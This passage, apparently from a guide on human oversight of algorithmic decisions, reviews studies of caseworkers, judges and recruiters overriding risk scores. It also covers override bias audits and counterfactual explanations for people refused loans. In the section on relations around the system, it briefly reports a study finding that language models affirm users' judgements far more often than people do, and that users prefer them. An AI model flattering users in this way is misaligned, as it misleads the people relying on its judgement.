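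The tool uses two models. One estimates the chance that the authorities will place the child outside the home, and the other estimates the chance that somebody will report the child again. The tool sorts each estimate into one of 20 numbered risk bands and displays the highest number that any child in the case received from either model. If a child scores 18 or more for placement, the tool adds the label "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still screen the case out, but only with a supervisor's approval.

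Some time after the launch, it emerged that database queries had been returning zeros for some inputs, so the tool could treat a family with a long history of reports as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with workers' decisions. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

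| What the screen displayed | Share of cases screened in |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label that should not have appeared | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, lower than it should have been | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Workers overrode 43% of the wrong labels, compared with 34% of all labels. This is a modest success, since they still followed most of the wrong labels.

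Workers did much better when scores were too low. Among cases that should have carried the label, they screened in about the same share whatever the screen displayed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too high influenced them more. Outside the top band, workers screened in cases with these scores about as often as cases for which the same score was correct.

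"Wrong" here means that the tool miscalculated, and a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child. The outcomes of the investigations are somewhat reassuring. In the 11 to 15 band, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, and for only 15% of the other investigated families. However, the people who decided whether to open a case may have relied on the same family history as the call workers, so this check is not fully independent.

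De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was a key reason for the corrections. Workers knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct history when the tool's inputs were zero. They had also made these decisions without a score before August 2016 and knew how to read the records. The researchers leave open whether staff who started later would perform as well.

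The workers may not have noticed any errors. Deciding mainly from the call and the records, and giving the score only some weight, would have produced much the same pattern. They clearly did not ignore the tool, because the share of cases screened in rose from 58% to 71% among those with a correct placement score of 18 or more, while the overall share stayed at about 45%. But cases wrongly missing the label were screened in about as often as those that had it, so the label alone can't explain the rise.

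It matters to the county, though not to the child, whether the worker noticed the error or decided from better evidence, because workers who don't notice a fault can't report it. The screen showed a score without inputs or reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of inputs might have helped workers find the fault, but might also have led them to trust the list and stop opening the records.

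### A trial with children's health as the outcome

The Allegheny study shows how workers treated wrong scores, but it can't show whether the tool made children safer. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this for a similar tool in a large Colorado county. They also mention two earlier evaluations of such tools, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) in Allegheny and by Rittenhouse and colleagues (2024). Both compared periods or groups without randomising, and found smaller racial disparities in child-protection interventions but less clear effects on children's welfare.

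The Colorado trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. For a random half of the households, teams deciding whom to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. They saw no score for the other households. The researchers then linked the children to statewide hospital records.

They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (p = 0.046, the chance of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect). Admissions with an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.068). New reports and removals to foster care did not change significantly, although the trial was too small to detect even a large effect on removals.

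When they saw scores, the teams chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen scores, compared with 6% when it had not. The meeting notes also included slightly more mentions of siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills infer that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the current allegation.

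The working conditions were unusually good. About five people discussed each case, and somebody read the whole allegation aloud before anyone looked up the score. The score did not use the allegation, so the team knew which evidence it had that the model lacked. That made it easier to avoid the double counting seen among radiologists. Workers had trained on examples where the score should not settle the matter, such as a clear allegation that a child with no history had been sexually abused, which state law requires the county to investigate. They could skip the score without penalty, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

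The trial varied only access to the score, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered. It also had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law did not allow that. Grimon and Mills estimate from simulations that the teams with scores did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This supports giving a score to a well-informed team, but it doesn't show how often such a team catches a wrong score.

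### Job centres where clerks almost never disagreed

The Polish program used 24 questions to assign each jobseeker to one of its three profiles. Eight answers came from existing records, and a clerk chose the rest from fixed lists during an interview. About a third of jobseekers ended up in the third profile, which in practice meant almost no help.

Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to a ministry figure in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Of the clerks, 49.3% had done it at least once, so many knew how. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives the rate as just under 1 in 100. Its author, Jędrzej Niklas, co-wrote a 2015 report on the program for the digital rights organisation Fundacja Panoptykon, based on statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and jobseekers.

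The clerks' offices evidently didn't think the program was nearly always right, although such accuracy could explain a low override rate. In a government evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

The clerk had the jobseeker sitting in front of her, so lack of independent information was not the main problem, but she did lack time. In 2014 each clerk was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. One short-staffed office dealt with 60 to 70 people a day, at about seven minutes each. Nationally, the average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to ask.

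To change a profile, the clerk had to type a justification, and she saw a reminder highlighted in green that the system registered every change. The ministry could inspect these records. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. Some local managers discouraged overrides or banned them.

Training didn't fill the gap, because it prepared clerks to catch a dishonest jobseeker but not a faulty program. In its training materials, the ministry told them that they could change a profile when a jobseeker's attitude seemed to contradict his answers. One question, about what made it hard to find work, had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record. A clerk with a homeless client had to choose something else, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions".

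Clerks could also influence the result without an official override, because they chose the answers. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the program calculated. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes others who adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker hoped for. The figure of 0.58% therefore understates how much clerks shaped the results. If a manager makes overrides difficult, staff who disagree with the program may change the inputs instead, and nobody can review their disagreement there.

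Poland's government abolished the program in 2019 for a different reason. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have defined which data the program could use.

### Why the job centres differed from the hotline

The override rates are not directly comparable, because Allegheny's 34% covers only the cases with the highest placement scores, while Poland's 0.58% covers every profile. But the gap is large, and the working conditions suggest several reasons for it.

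| | Allegheny | Colorado | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A call worker, with a supervisor for some cases | A team of about five | One clerk |
| Independent information | The call and the county's records | The allegation and the county's records | The jobseeker's own account |
| Time | Enough to inspect the records | Under 15 minutes for about three cases in four | Often under seven minutes, including the interview |
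| Cost of disagreeing | Supervisor's approval to screen out the highest scores | None | Typed justification and a permanent record |

Allegheny also made it harder in some cases for workers to disagree with the algorithm than to agree, yet they still disagreed in a third of those cases. This may be because a supervisor who approves an override shares responsibility for it, whereas in Poland only the clerk's name was on the record. But requiring approval could easily discourage overrides if the supervisor always refuses.

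In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) groups the influences on Polish clerks into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Her main criticism is that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected these influences. The Polish case supports her criticism, because training clerks to resist automation bias would not have given them more time or protected them from their managers.

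Targets can discourage checking even when nobody forbids it. Australia's Robodebt scheme had targets for the number of debt notices, so an employee who stopped to check a notice fell behind, and if she withdrew it, her work might not count towards the target. Poland had a milder version. Job centres with better performance figures received extra money that could go to staff as bonuses, and clerks gave places on programmes to the jobseekers most likely to find work. A benefits office could instead count reviewed claims, whether the caseworker accepts or rejects the score. This removes the pressure towards one answer but still rewards speed, so the office also needs to decide how long a review should take.

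### Work out the minutes per case

The time for each case follows from a simple formula:

minutes per case = (number of caseworkers × minutes each has for reviews) ÷ cases per day

The benefits office with 10,000 claims a year receives about 45 on each of its 220 working days. If one caseworker reviews them all and has six hours a day to do it, after breaks, meetings and other duties, she has 360 / 45 = 8 minutes for each claim.

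The office then has to estimate how long a proper check takes. Comparing the score with the file might take five minutes. If a third of the claims also need 15 minutes for opening original records or telephoning the claimant, that adds an average of five minutes per claim. Recording the reason for the decision takes another two. That makes 12 minutes per claim, or nine hours a day, so the office needs one and a half caseworkers.

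If it can't pay for them, it should review fewer claims. Reviewing only the 2,000 claims where the model is least confident would leave about nine a day, with 40 minutes for each. Keeping all 45 and expecting the caseworker to read faster is the worst choice.

The same calculation shows how little time the Polish clerks had. Sixty-five interviews of seven minutes take 455 minutes, which leaves 25 in an eight-hour day without breaks. If one clerk did them all and each justification took ten minutes, she could change at most two profiles a day, or about 3%. At the national rate of 0.58%, she would have changed one every two or three days. Lack of time alone therefore doesn't explain why clerks changed so few profiles, and fear and habit probably explain much of the rest.

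An average also hides how much cases vary. In Colorado, nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, including the quarter of discussions that lasted 15 minutes or more. Difficult cases take longer anyway, so this doesn't prove that the extra minutes caused the benefit. But an office that stopped every discussion after ten minutes would cut short the cases in which the tool seemed most useful. Caseworkers need permission to spend half an hour on one claim without having to make up the time on others.

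### Information and grounds for disagreeing

The overseer should have access to the original records, because a copy of the model's inputs would repeat any mistakes in them. If Allegheny's workers had seen only what the tool used, they would have found a zero in the file and a score that matched it. In the benefits office, the caseworker needs the payslip itself and the claimant's telephone number. She also needs practice at deciding without a score. New staff could spend their first weeks on claims with the score hidden, which would give them some of the experience Allegheny's workers had gained before the tool was introduced.

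The overseer also has to know what the score means. In Colorado, the highest possible score, 20, corresponded to a 48% chance of removal from home within two years, so slightly more than half of the children with that score would be expected to stay at home. The screen also showed the percentage in a corner, but teams seem to have discussed only the score.

Before launch, the office should write down when a caseworker should override the model. Two grounds cover most of the examples so far. An input may be wrong, like the stranger's salary, or the case may involve something the model doesn't take into account, like a hospital stay or homelessness. A caseworker can tick one of these on a form and add a sentence, which is much faster than writing a justification from scratch. The form also needs a box for other reasons, because nobody can list every way a model can fail.

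Such a list also gives the office useful information. If "wrong input" suddenly becomes common, somebody should check the database. In Allegheny, such a record might have pointed to the queries that returned zeros, if workers had noticed the mismatch.

### Paperwork and protection

Agreeing with a score should take as much work as overriding it. If only an override requires a written reason, a tired caseworker saves time by accepting the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which having to answer for decisions reduced automation bias. In Poland, accountability had the wrong effect because clerks had to answer for changing a profile but not for accepting a bad one.

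The office could ask caseworkers to write one sentence on every claim, naming a document they checked. Many will soon write the same sentence each time, so a supervisor could also review a random 5% of all decisions, about two a day in the benefits office. Each decision would then have the same chance of being reviewed, whether the caseworker accepts every score or often disagrees.

Overseers need the power to change how a system is used, not just authority on paper. When the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group couldn't change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In the benefits office, a caseworker's override should take effect without a manager's consent, at least when it keeps a payment going until someone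 reviews the claim.

The EDPS also warns that overseers may accept an output because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to be right. Punishing each such mistake is misguided, because on yes-or-no questions a caseworker can be wrong in 45% of her overrides and still improve accuracy. If wrongly stopping a payment does five times as much harm as wrongly continuing it, overriding a "stop" is worthwhile whenever the override has more than a one-in-six chance of being right.

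Managers should judge an override by what the caseworker knew at the time and whether she checked what she could. They can still act on a long record of poor overrides, and they should act when a caseworker has long accepted obvious errors. They should put these rules in writing before the first dispute, because a caseworker who has seen a colleague disciplined for an override is unlikely to rely on a verbal promise.

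### The people around the system

These measures all concern what a single overseer can see and is allowed to do. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends at least as much on relations between people. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through contact with others. On this view, a professional's ability to catch errors can change from one workplace to the next, because it depends on her relations with colleagues, the system's developers and the people her decisions affect.

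Banks fears that AI systems will weaken these relations. A precise-looking score or a fluent answer may make a caseworker less likely to ask a colleague. Language models may make this worse. A study she cites found that leading models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and that users preferred the models that agreed with them.

Banks does not test this argument about oversight, but some of the field evidence fits it. The Colorado teams discussed every case until they agreed, while the Polish clerk decided alone. However, the trial did not compare teams with individuals, and five people can all defer to the same score or supervisor. A ten-minute discussion among five people also uses 50 minutes of staff time, so a benefits office could hold one for only a few claims a day.

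Contact with developers costs less and may prevent more errors. Allegheny's workers compensated for many wrong scores case by case, but later families were still scored using the same faulty queries. Caseworkers and technicians could spend an hour each week reviewing that week's overrides together. The caseworkers would learn what information the model lacks, and the technicians would hear about problems such as a missing answer for homelessness or a salary attributed to the wrong person.

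## Check whether overrides add or remove bias

Human oversight can fail on fairness in two ways. Suppose a benefits office trained its model on old investigations that concentrated on claimants born abroad, so the model gives these claimants higher scores than their claims deserve. If the caseworker accepts the scores, she passes the model's bias on to the claimants. Alternatively, the model might treat claimants alike wherever they were born, but she overrides it more readily for people who remind her of her own family, which adds a bias the model didn't have.

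These failures call for opposite remedies. Encouraging caseworkers to disagree more often helps when the model is biased, but it lets their own preferences affect more decisions when the model is fair. An office therefore needs to know which problem it has before it changes its instructions to staff.

### An experiment with a biased model and a fair one

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested for both failures in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. For the hiring half of the experiment, the applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. For the lending half, each received a loan, tripled it in an imaginary project and decided how much to pay back.

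The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and the score from a questionnaire that stood in for a job interview. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The generic models were right about 91% of the time and the fair ones 84.5%. Both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data.

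In summer 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had added up more numbers or paid back more money.

The screen showed the two applicants side by side. Each characteristic had a grade based on LIME, such as "++" for being male and "− −" for being female, and an overall grade appeared at the bottom. The researchers also told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, so participants had a clearer view of the model's bias than most real overseers get.

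| Help from a model | Choices by gender | Choices by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No bias either way | Bias not reduced |
| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The generic model reversed the gender bias, despite the warning and the visible grades.

Participants paid limited attention to either model. When one applicant had an overall "+" and the other a "−", they chose the "+" applicant only about 55% of the time. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Most would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The low agreement fits that conclusion, but the generic model still turned a preference for women into one for men. An office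 therefore can't assume that staff who often disagree with a biased model are protecting people from it.

Participants who had said before the task that they favoured a type of applicant chose that type more often. This link was equally strong with the fair model, the generic one and no model. The fair model therefore didn't restrain these preferences, but it also didn't help people discriminate more precisely, which the researchers had considered a risk.

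The stakes were only a few euros, and adding numbers for five minutes is not much like a real job. Professionals who discussed the experiment afterwards found it relevant to their work but questioned the choice of characteristics. The experiment also used simple models from 2023. A 2025 study by Wilson and colleagues found that biased hiring recommendations from language models also change people's decisions, so newer systems haven't removed the problem.

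### Loyalty to the employer

Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They distinguished their own biases from those of their company and of society, but saw representing the company as their job. When the company's interest conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, but the attitude exposes a weakness in relying on individual conscience. The discriminatory models in the experiment were also the more accurate ones, so a loyal bank employee who sees how well they predict repayment has a business reason to follow them, even if she thinks the results are unfair. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she has the power and knowledge to oversee the model but lacks fitting intentions, because she gives fairness too little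 weight.

The interviewees wanted better guidance on when to override a recommendation. A bank's managers could add "the score depends on gender or nationality" to its written grounds for an override, so that an employee who rejects such a score is loyally following company policy. The interviewees also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

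### Kentucky judges and the same recommendation

The experiment measured choices under controlled conditions. In US courts, researchers have studied what happens when judges override recommendations about real defendants.

In Kentucky, a court officer used a 12-question checklist to score each arrested person from 0 to 24. A new charge while another case was pending, for example, added seven points. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that judges heard whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the exact score. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, so that they could leave jail without paying. Just before the law, judges had set no money bail in only 32% of these cases.

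In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compared the change in these cases with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. The share of decisions without money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but by only 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, judges treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally. Afterwards, white defendants in these bands were 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail, and a gap remained between white and Black defendants with identical scores. Judges were therefore overriding the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants.

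This doesn't mean that individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When Albright accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the law, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general. Their response was 4.1 points smaller for each extra 10 percentage points in that share, so a judge with 30% Black defendants would have responded about 10 points less than one with 5%.

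Albright's design can show that the law widened the gap, provided nothing else changed at the same time for lower-risk defendants only. It can't explain why some judges responded less. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in racially mixed places, but the link between judges' responses and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural.

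Earlier results were less favourable to the judges. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) analysed 383,080 decisions about male defendants and found that differences between judges explained most of the widening gap for low-risk defendants but not for moderate-risk ones. The later result is more reliable because it uses only a period when the checklist was stable, whereas the checklist changed during the four years covered by the 2019 analysis. But the later result doesn't rule out unequal treatment by individual judges. A revised version of the paper (Albright, 2025) focuses on the overall effect of the recommendation, which increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off, and leaves race out of its main conclusions.

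### Virginia judges and young defendants

Virginia's courts introduced a risk score for sentencing nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s. Low-risk defendants were recommended for an alternative to prison or jail, but judges followed the recommendation in fewer than half of these cases. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared sentences before and after the change for offenders who were and weren't eligible for the score.

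Many overrides helped young defendants. Youth raised the score because younger people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. The score still raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In the researchers' simulation of judges following every recommendation, the increase was 15 points.

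Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across the state, though they couldn't rule out a moderate relative increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts where the score had most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high scores. But these courts may have differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't observe, and race wasn't an input to the score, so the study can't show what judges thought when they saw a high score.

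Neither study can fully show whether the overrides were correct. If a judge keeps someone in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. Economists have partly solved this problem by studying courts that assign cases to judges almost at random, so that judges see similar defendants on average but release different shares of them. The economists use the misconduct of the people each judge releases to estimate how many defendants would have broken the rules if everyone had been released. They can then test whether a judge does better than the algorithm would at the same release rate.

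This method measures whether overrides improve accuracy, so it doesn't settle whether they are fair. It also requires guessing about defendants whom nearly every judge detains. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided some of these problems by giving a judge the risk score only in randomly selected cases.

### Recruiters who made the lists more balanced

Overrides can also reduce bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025 at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each job, an algorithm recommended 100 people from a CV database. The recruiter could look at these recommendations before searching by hand, or skip them.

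The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men whom they contacted. A ratio of 1 means parity, and 0.8 means that recruiters contacted 80 women for every 100 men if equal numbers were available.

| Candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| *Recruiter looked at the recommendations* | |
| The algorithm's top picks | 0.710 |
| People contacted from the recommendations | 0.791 |
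| People contacted after a further search by hand | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted | 0.854 |
| *Recruiter skipped the recommendations* | |
| Everyone contacted | 0.813 |

Across all jobs, the algorithm's top picks had a ratio of 0.699, so contacting them automatically would have produced the least balanced lists. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched further produced the most balanced ones.

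The recruiters chose when to use the algorithm, often based on a job's difficulty and industry. They may have used it more for jobs that suited a more balanced group of candidates anyway. The algorithm's top picks were slightly more balanced for the jobs where they used it than for all jobs. The comparison between 0.854 and 0.813 is therefore weak evidence that seeing recommendations makes recruiters fairer. The rise from 0.710 to 0.791 is stronger evidence that recruiters improve on the algorithm's choices, because both figures come from the same jobs.

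A balanced list isn't necessarily a fair one. The ratio counts everyone with a CV online, qualified or not, so it could fall in a month with many vacancies for electricians even if nobody discriminated. Kaya and Bogers also don't know who was hired. But candidates on more balanced lists responded positively at least as often as those on less balanced ones, which suggests that recruiters weren't sacrificing suitability for balance.

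Jobindex had stopped showing its recruiters a candidate's name, photo, age or gender in 2021, whereas the Joint Research Centre's participants saw gender and nationality on every screen. This could explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, although neither tested it. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the algorithm learned its bias from decisions made before the change, when recruiters could still see photos and names.

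How carefully recruiters choose candidates may also matter. When recruiters searched by hand, the ratio was 0.687 for the candidates in their search results and 0.813 for those they contacted. Hiding gender is easy and worth trying wherever overseers don't need to know it, but it isn't a complete remedy, because recruiters working without the algorithm still contacted fewer women.

### Compare overrides within each recommendation

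An office can't detect unequal treatment from its overall override rate. Suppose the benefits office reviews 1,000 claims from people born in the country and 1,000 from people born abroad. For each group, the model recommends stopping 200 payments, and caseworkers override 10% of its recommendations.

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" recommendations overridden | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
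| "Pay" recommendations overridden | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All recommendations overridden | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Payments stopped after review | 140 | 260 |

The bottom row shows the effect on claimants. The model alone would have stopped the same number of payments in both groups, but after review, people born abroad lose nearly twice as many as people born in the country. To see why, the office has to compare the groups separately for "stop" and "pay". Caseworkers mostly used their overrides to keep payments going for people born in the country and to stop them for people born abroad.

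The office should also compare claims that have similar scores. If the model recommends "stop" for every score above 70, most flagged claimants born in the country might score 72 while most born abroad score 95. Caseworkers would then have good reason to override the recommendation more often for the first group. In Kentucky, where Black defendants had higher scores on average, Albright dealt with the same problem by comparing people with equal scores.

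The office can also compare the two groups within each caseworker's claims. As in Kentucky, the gap may arise because caseworkers who rarely override handle more claims from people born abroad. Such a gap is just as unfair to claimants as one caused by caseworkers treating the groups differently, but training each caseworker to treat both groups alike would do little to close it. Agreeing on common grounds for overrides or distributing claims at random would work better.

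When numbers are small, a gap between groups can easily be due to chance. With 20 "stop" recommendations in each group instead of 200, the same rates would mean eight overrides against two. Even if caseworkers treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would occur about once in 15 times. An office with few overrides should combine several months of data before drawing conclusions, and shouldn't judge one caseworker on a handful of cases.

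### When unequal rates are fair

Even a large gap doesn't prove bias, because the model may make different mistakes about different groups. In the table, the model might have been wrong in 80 of the 200 "stop" recommendations for people born in the country, but in only 20 of the 200 for people born abroad. It might also have been wrong in 20 of the "pay" recommendations for people born in the country and 80 of those for people born abroad. Caseworkers who corrected every error and made none of their own would then produce the numbers shown.

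Equal override rates can hide bias for the same reason. If a model overstates the risk of people born abroad, a score of 80 corresponds to a lower actual risk for them than for other claimants. A fair caseworker should then override their "stop" recommendations more often, and one who overrides both groups at the same rate leaves the model's bias in place. Comparing people with the same score is a fair test only if that score corresponds to the same actual risk in both groups.

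The office therefore has to reinvestigate a random sample from each group, including claims where the caseworker accepted the recommendation. It can then calculate correction and false override rates for each group. Suppose 60 of the 200 "stop" recommendations in each group turn out to be wrong:

| "Stop" recommendations | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and overridden | 50 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
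| Right, but overridden | 30 of 140 | 5 of 140 |
| Correction rate | 83% | 25% |
| False override rate | 21% | 4% |

Here caseworkers give people born in the country the benefit of the doubt far more often, whether or not they deserve it. This is much stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the override rates alone. The people who reinvestigate the claims should not see where a claimant was born, or they may repeat the caseworkers' bias and make it look correct.

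Sometimes the groups differ in ways that ought to matter. Virginia's judges overrode the score more often for young people because of a principle about culpability, not because the score misjudged their risk. Some people will call that age discrimination and others will call it justice, and statistics can't settle the disagreement. If the benefits office includes similar exceptions in its written grounds for overrides, such as a hospital stay, it can check whether people born abroad receive them when they qualify.

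The office can only make these comparisons if it knows which group each claimant belongs to. When Jobindex hid gender from its recruiters, it also stopped asking new candidates for it, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer gender from first names. First names indicate gender fairly well, but they would be a poor guide to where someone was born. It would be better to hide such information from the caseworker but let an auditor link it to the override records.

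## Explain the decision to the person it affects

A claimant knows only her own claim, so she can't see the patterns an auditor may find across thousands of claims. When the office stops her payment, she may want to know what information it used, whether that information is true, and what would have to change for her to get the money. An explanation that answers one of these questions well may not answer the others.

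### What the office used, whether it is true, and what would change the result

To learn what the office used, the claimant needs a short account of the procedure. It should explain which kinds of data went into the model, which counted most in her case, and what the caseworker did with the score. Shapley values and similar methods can help the office identify the main factors.

She needs to see the entries themselves to check whether the information is true. "Undeclared income" gives her little to dispute, but if she has never worked for a haulage firm, she can challenge "€1,400 a month from a haulage firm, according to the tax records". This takes no explanation method, because the office only has to print what is in the file.

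A counterfactual explanation tells the person affected by a decision what would have had to be different for the result to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions without disclosing the model.

Suppose a lender calculates

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

with both amounts in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 30, so the lender refuses her. She would pass with an income of 35, or with a debt of about 6.7.

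Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. Counterfactuals are weakest at helping people contest a decision, because a counterfactual includes only the facts it changes. Suppose the applicant has already repaid 4 of her debt of 10, but the credit register doesn't show it yet. With the correct debt, her score is 42 and she should get the loan. If a letter tells her that she would pass with an income of 35, it describes the model correctly but gives her no reason to check the recorded debt.

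### The nearest change depends on the ruler

Many changes would get the applicant to 40, and a lender normally reports the smallest. Wachter and colleagues have software search for altered data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the score for the altered data, and d is the distance from the applicant's real data x. The software raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. The result depends on how d measures distance, as three common measures show:

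| Change | Euros added up (thousands) | Straight-line distance | Percentages added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income to 35 | 5.0 | 5.0 | **17%** |
| Debt to 6.7 | **3.3** | 3.3 | 33% |
| Income to 31.5 and debt to 7.7 | 3.8 | **2.8** | 28% |

Each measure gives a different answer (in bold). Wachter and colleagues preferred to divide each change by how much applicants typically differ on that input. If incomes typically lie 10 from the median and debts lie 4 from it, the income change comes to 5/10 = 0.5 and the debt change to 3.3/4 = 0.83, so the lender would tell her to earn more. But the spread among other applicants doesn't show which change is easier for her. A nurse on a fixed pay scale may find it much easier to pay off part of a loan.

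Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that this gives the lender much unchecked power, because the lender decides which facts the applicant hears about. Offering her several routes and letting her choose solves much of the problem with almost no extra work.

### Advice a person can follow

Researchers use the word "recourse" for a person's ability to get a different decision by changing things within her control. A counterfactual can be true and still offer no recourse. "If you were ten years older, you would have the loan" may help her challenge the model as discriminatory, but she can't change her age. Software that searches for counterfactuals can exclude such inputs, or allow an input to change in only one direction. Education, for example, can rise but not fall.

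Inputs also affect each other. The counterfactual with an income of 35 keeps the debt at 10, but somebody who earns more may also repay more. If the applicant puts half of any extra income towards her debt, each extra thousand adds 2 points through income and 1.5 through debt. She then needs a rise of about 2.9 thousand instead of 5 thousand. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that advice should therefore be based on a causal model of what happens when a person acts. They are right in principle, but a lender rarely knows how an applicant will spend a pay rise.

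The advice must also still be valid by the time she has followed it. A minimal counterfactual puts her exactly on the cut-off, so even a slightly stricter model would leave her below it. Suppose the lender raises the weight on debt from 3 to 3.5 while she is working towards her target. She would then score 35 with an income of 35 and a debt of 10, or under 37 with an income of 30 and a debt of 6.7. Either way, the lender would refuse her again, even though she had followed its advice.

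One remedy is to add a margin, for example by advising an income of 37.5, which would have passed under both versions. Every applicant then has to do more in order to protect some of them. Some methods choose such margins automatically, but De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2025) show in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that even these can fail when the world changes while a person is acting. The lender controls its own model, so it would do better to promise to honour its advice for a fixed period than to predict what will pass later.

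A refusal letter for this applicant could then contain four short statements:

- We used your income (€30,000, from your tax return) and your debt (€10,000, from the credit register).
- If either figure is wrong, send us proof and we will recalculate.
- You would qualify with an income of €35,000 and the same debt, or with the same income and a debt of €6,600.
- We will honour these figures for six months if nothing else in your application changes.

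The lender has to round the debt down, because at €6,700 she would score 39.9.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, is the leading judgment on what the General Data Protection Regulation requires people to be told.

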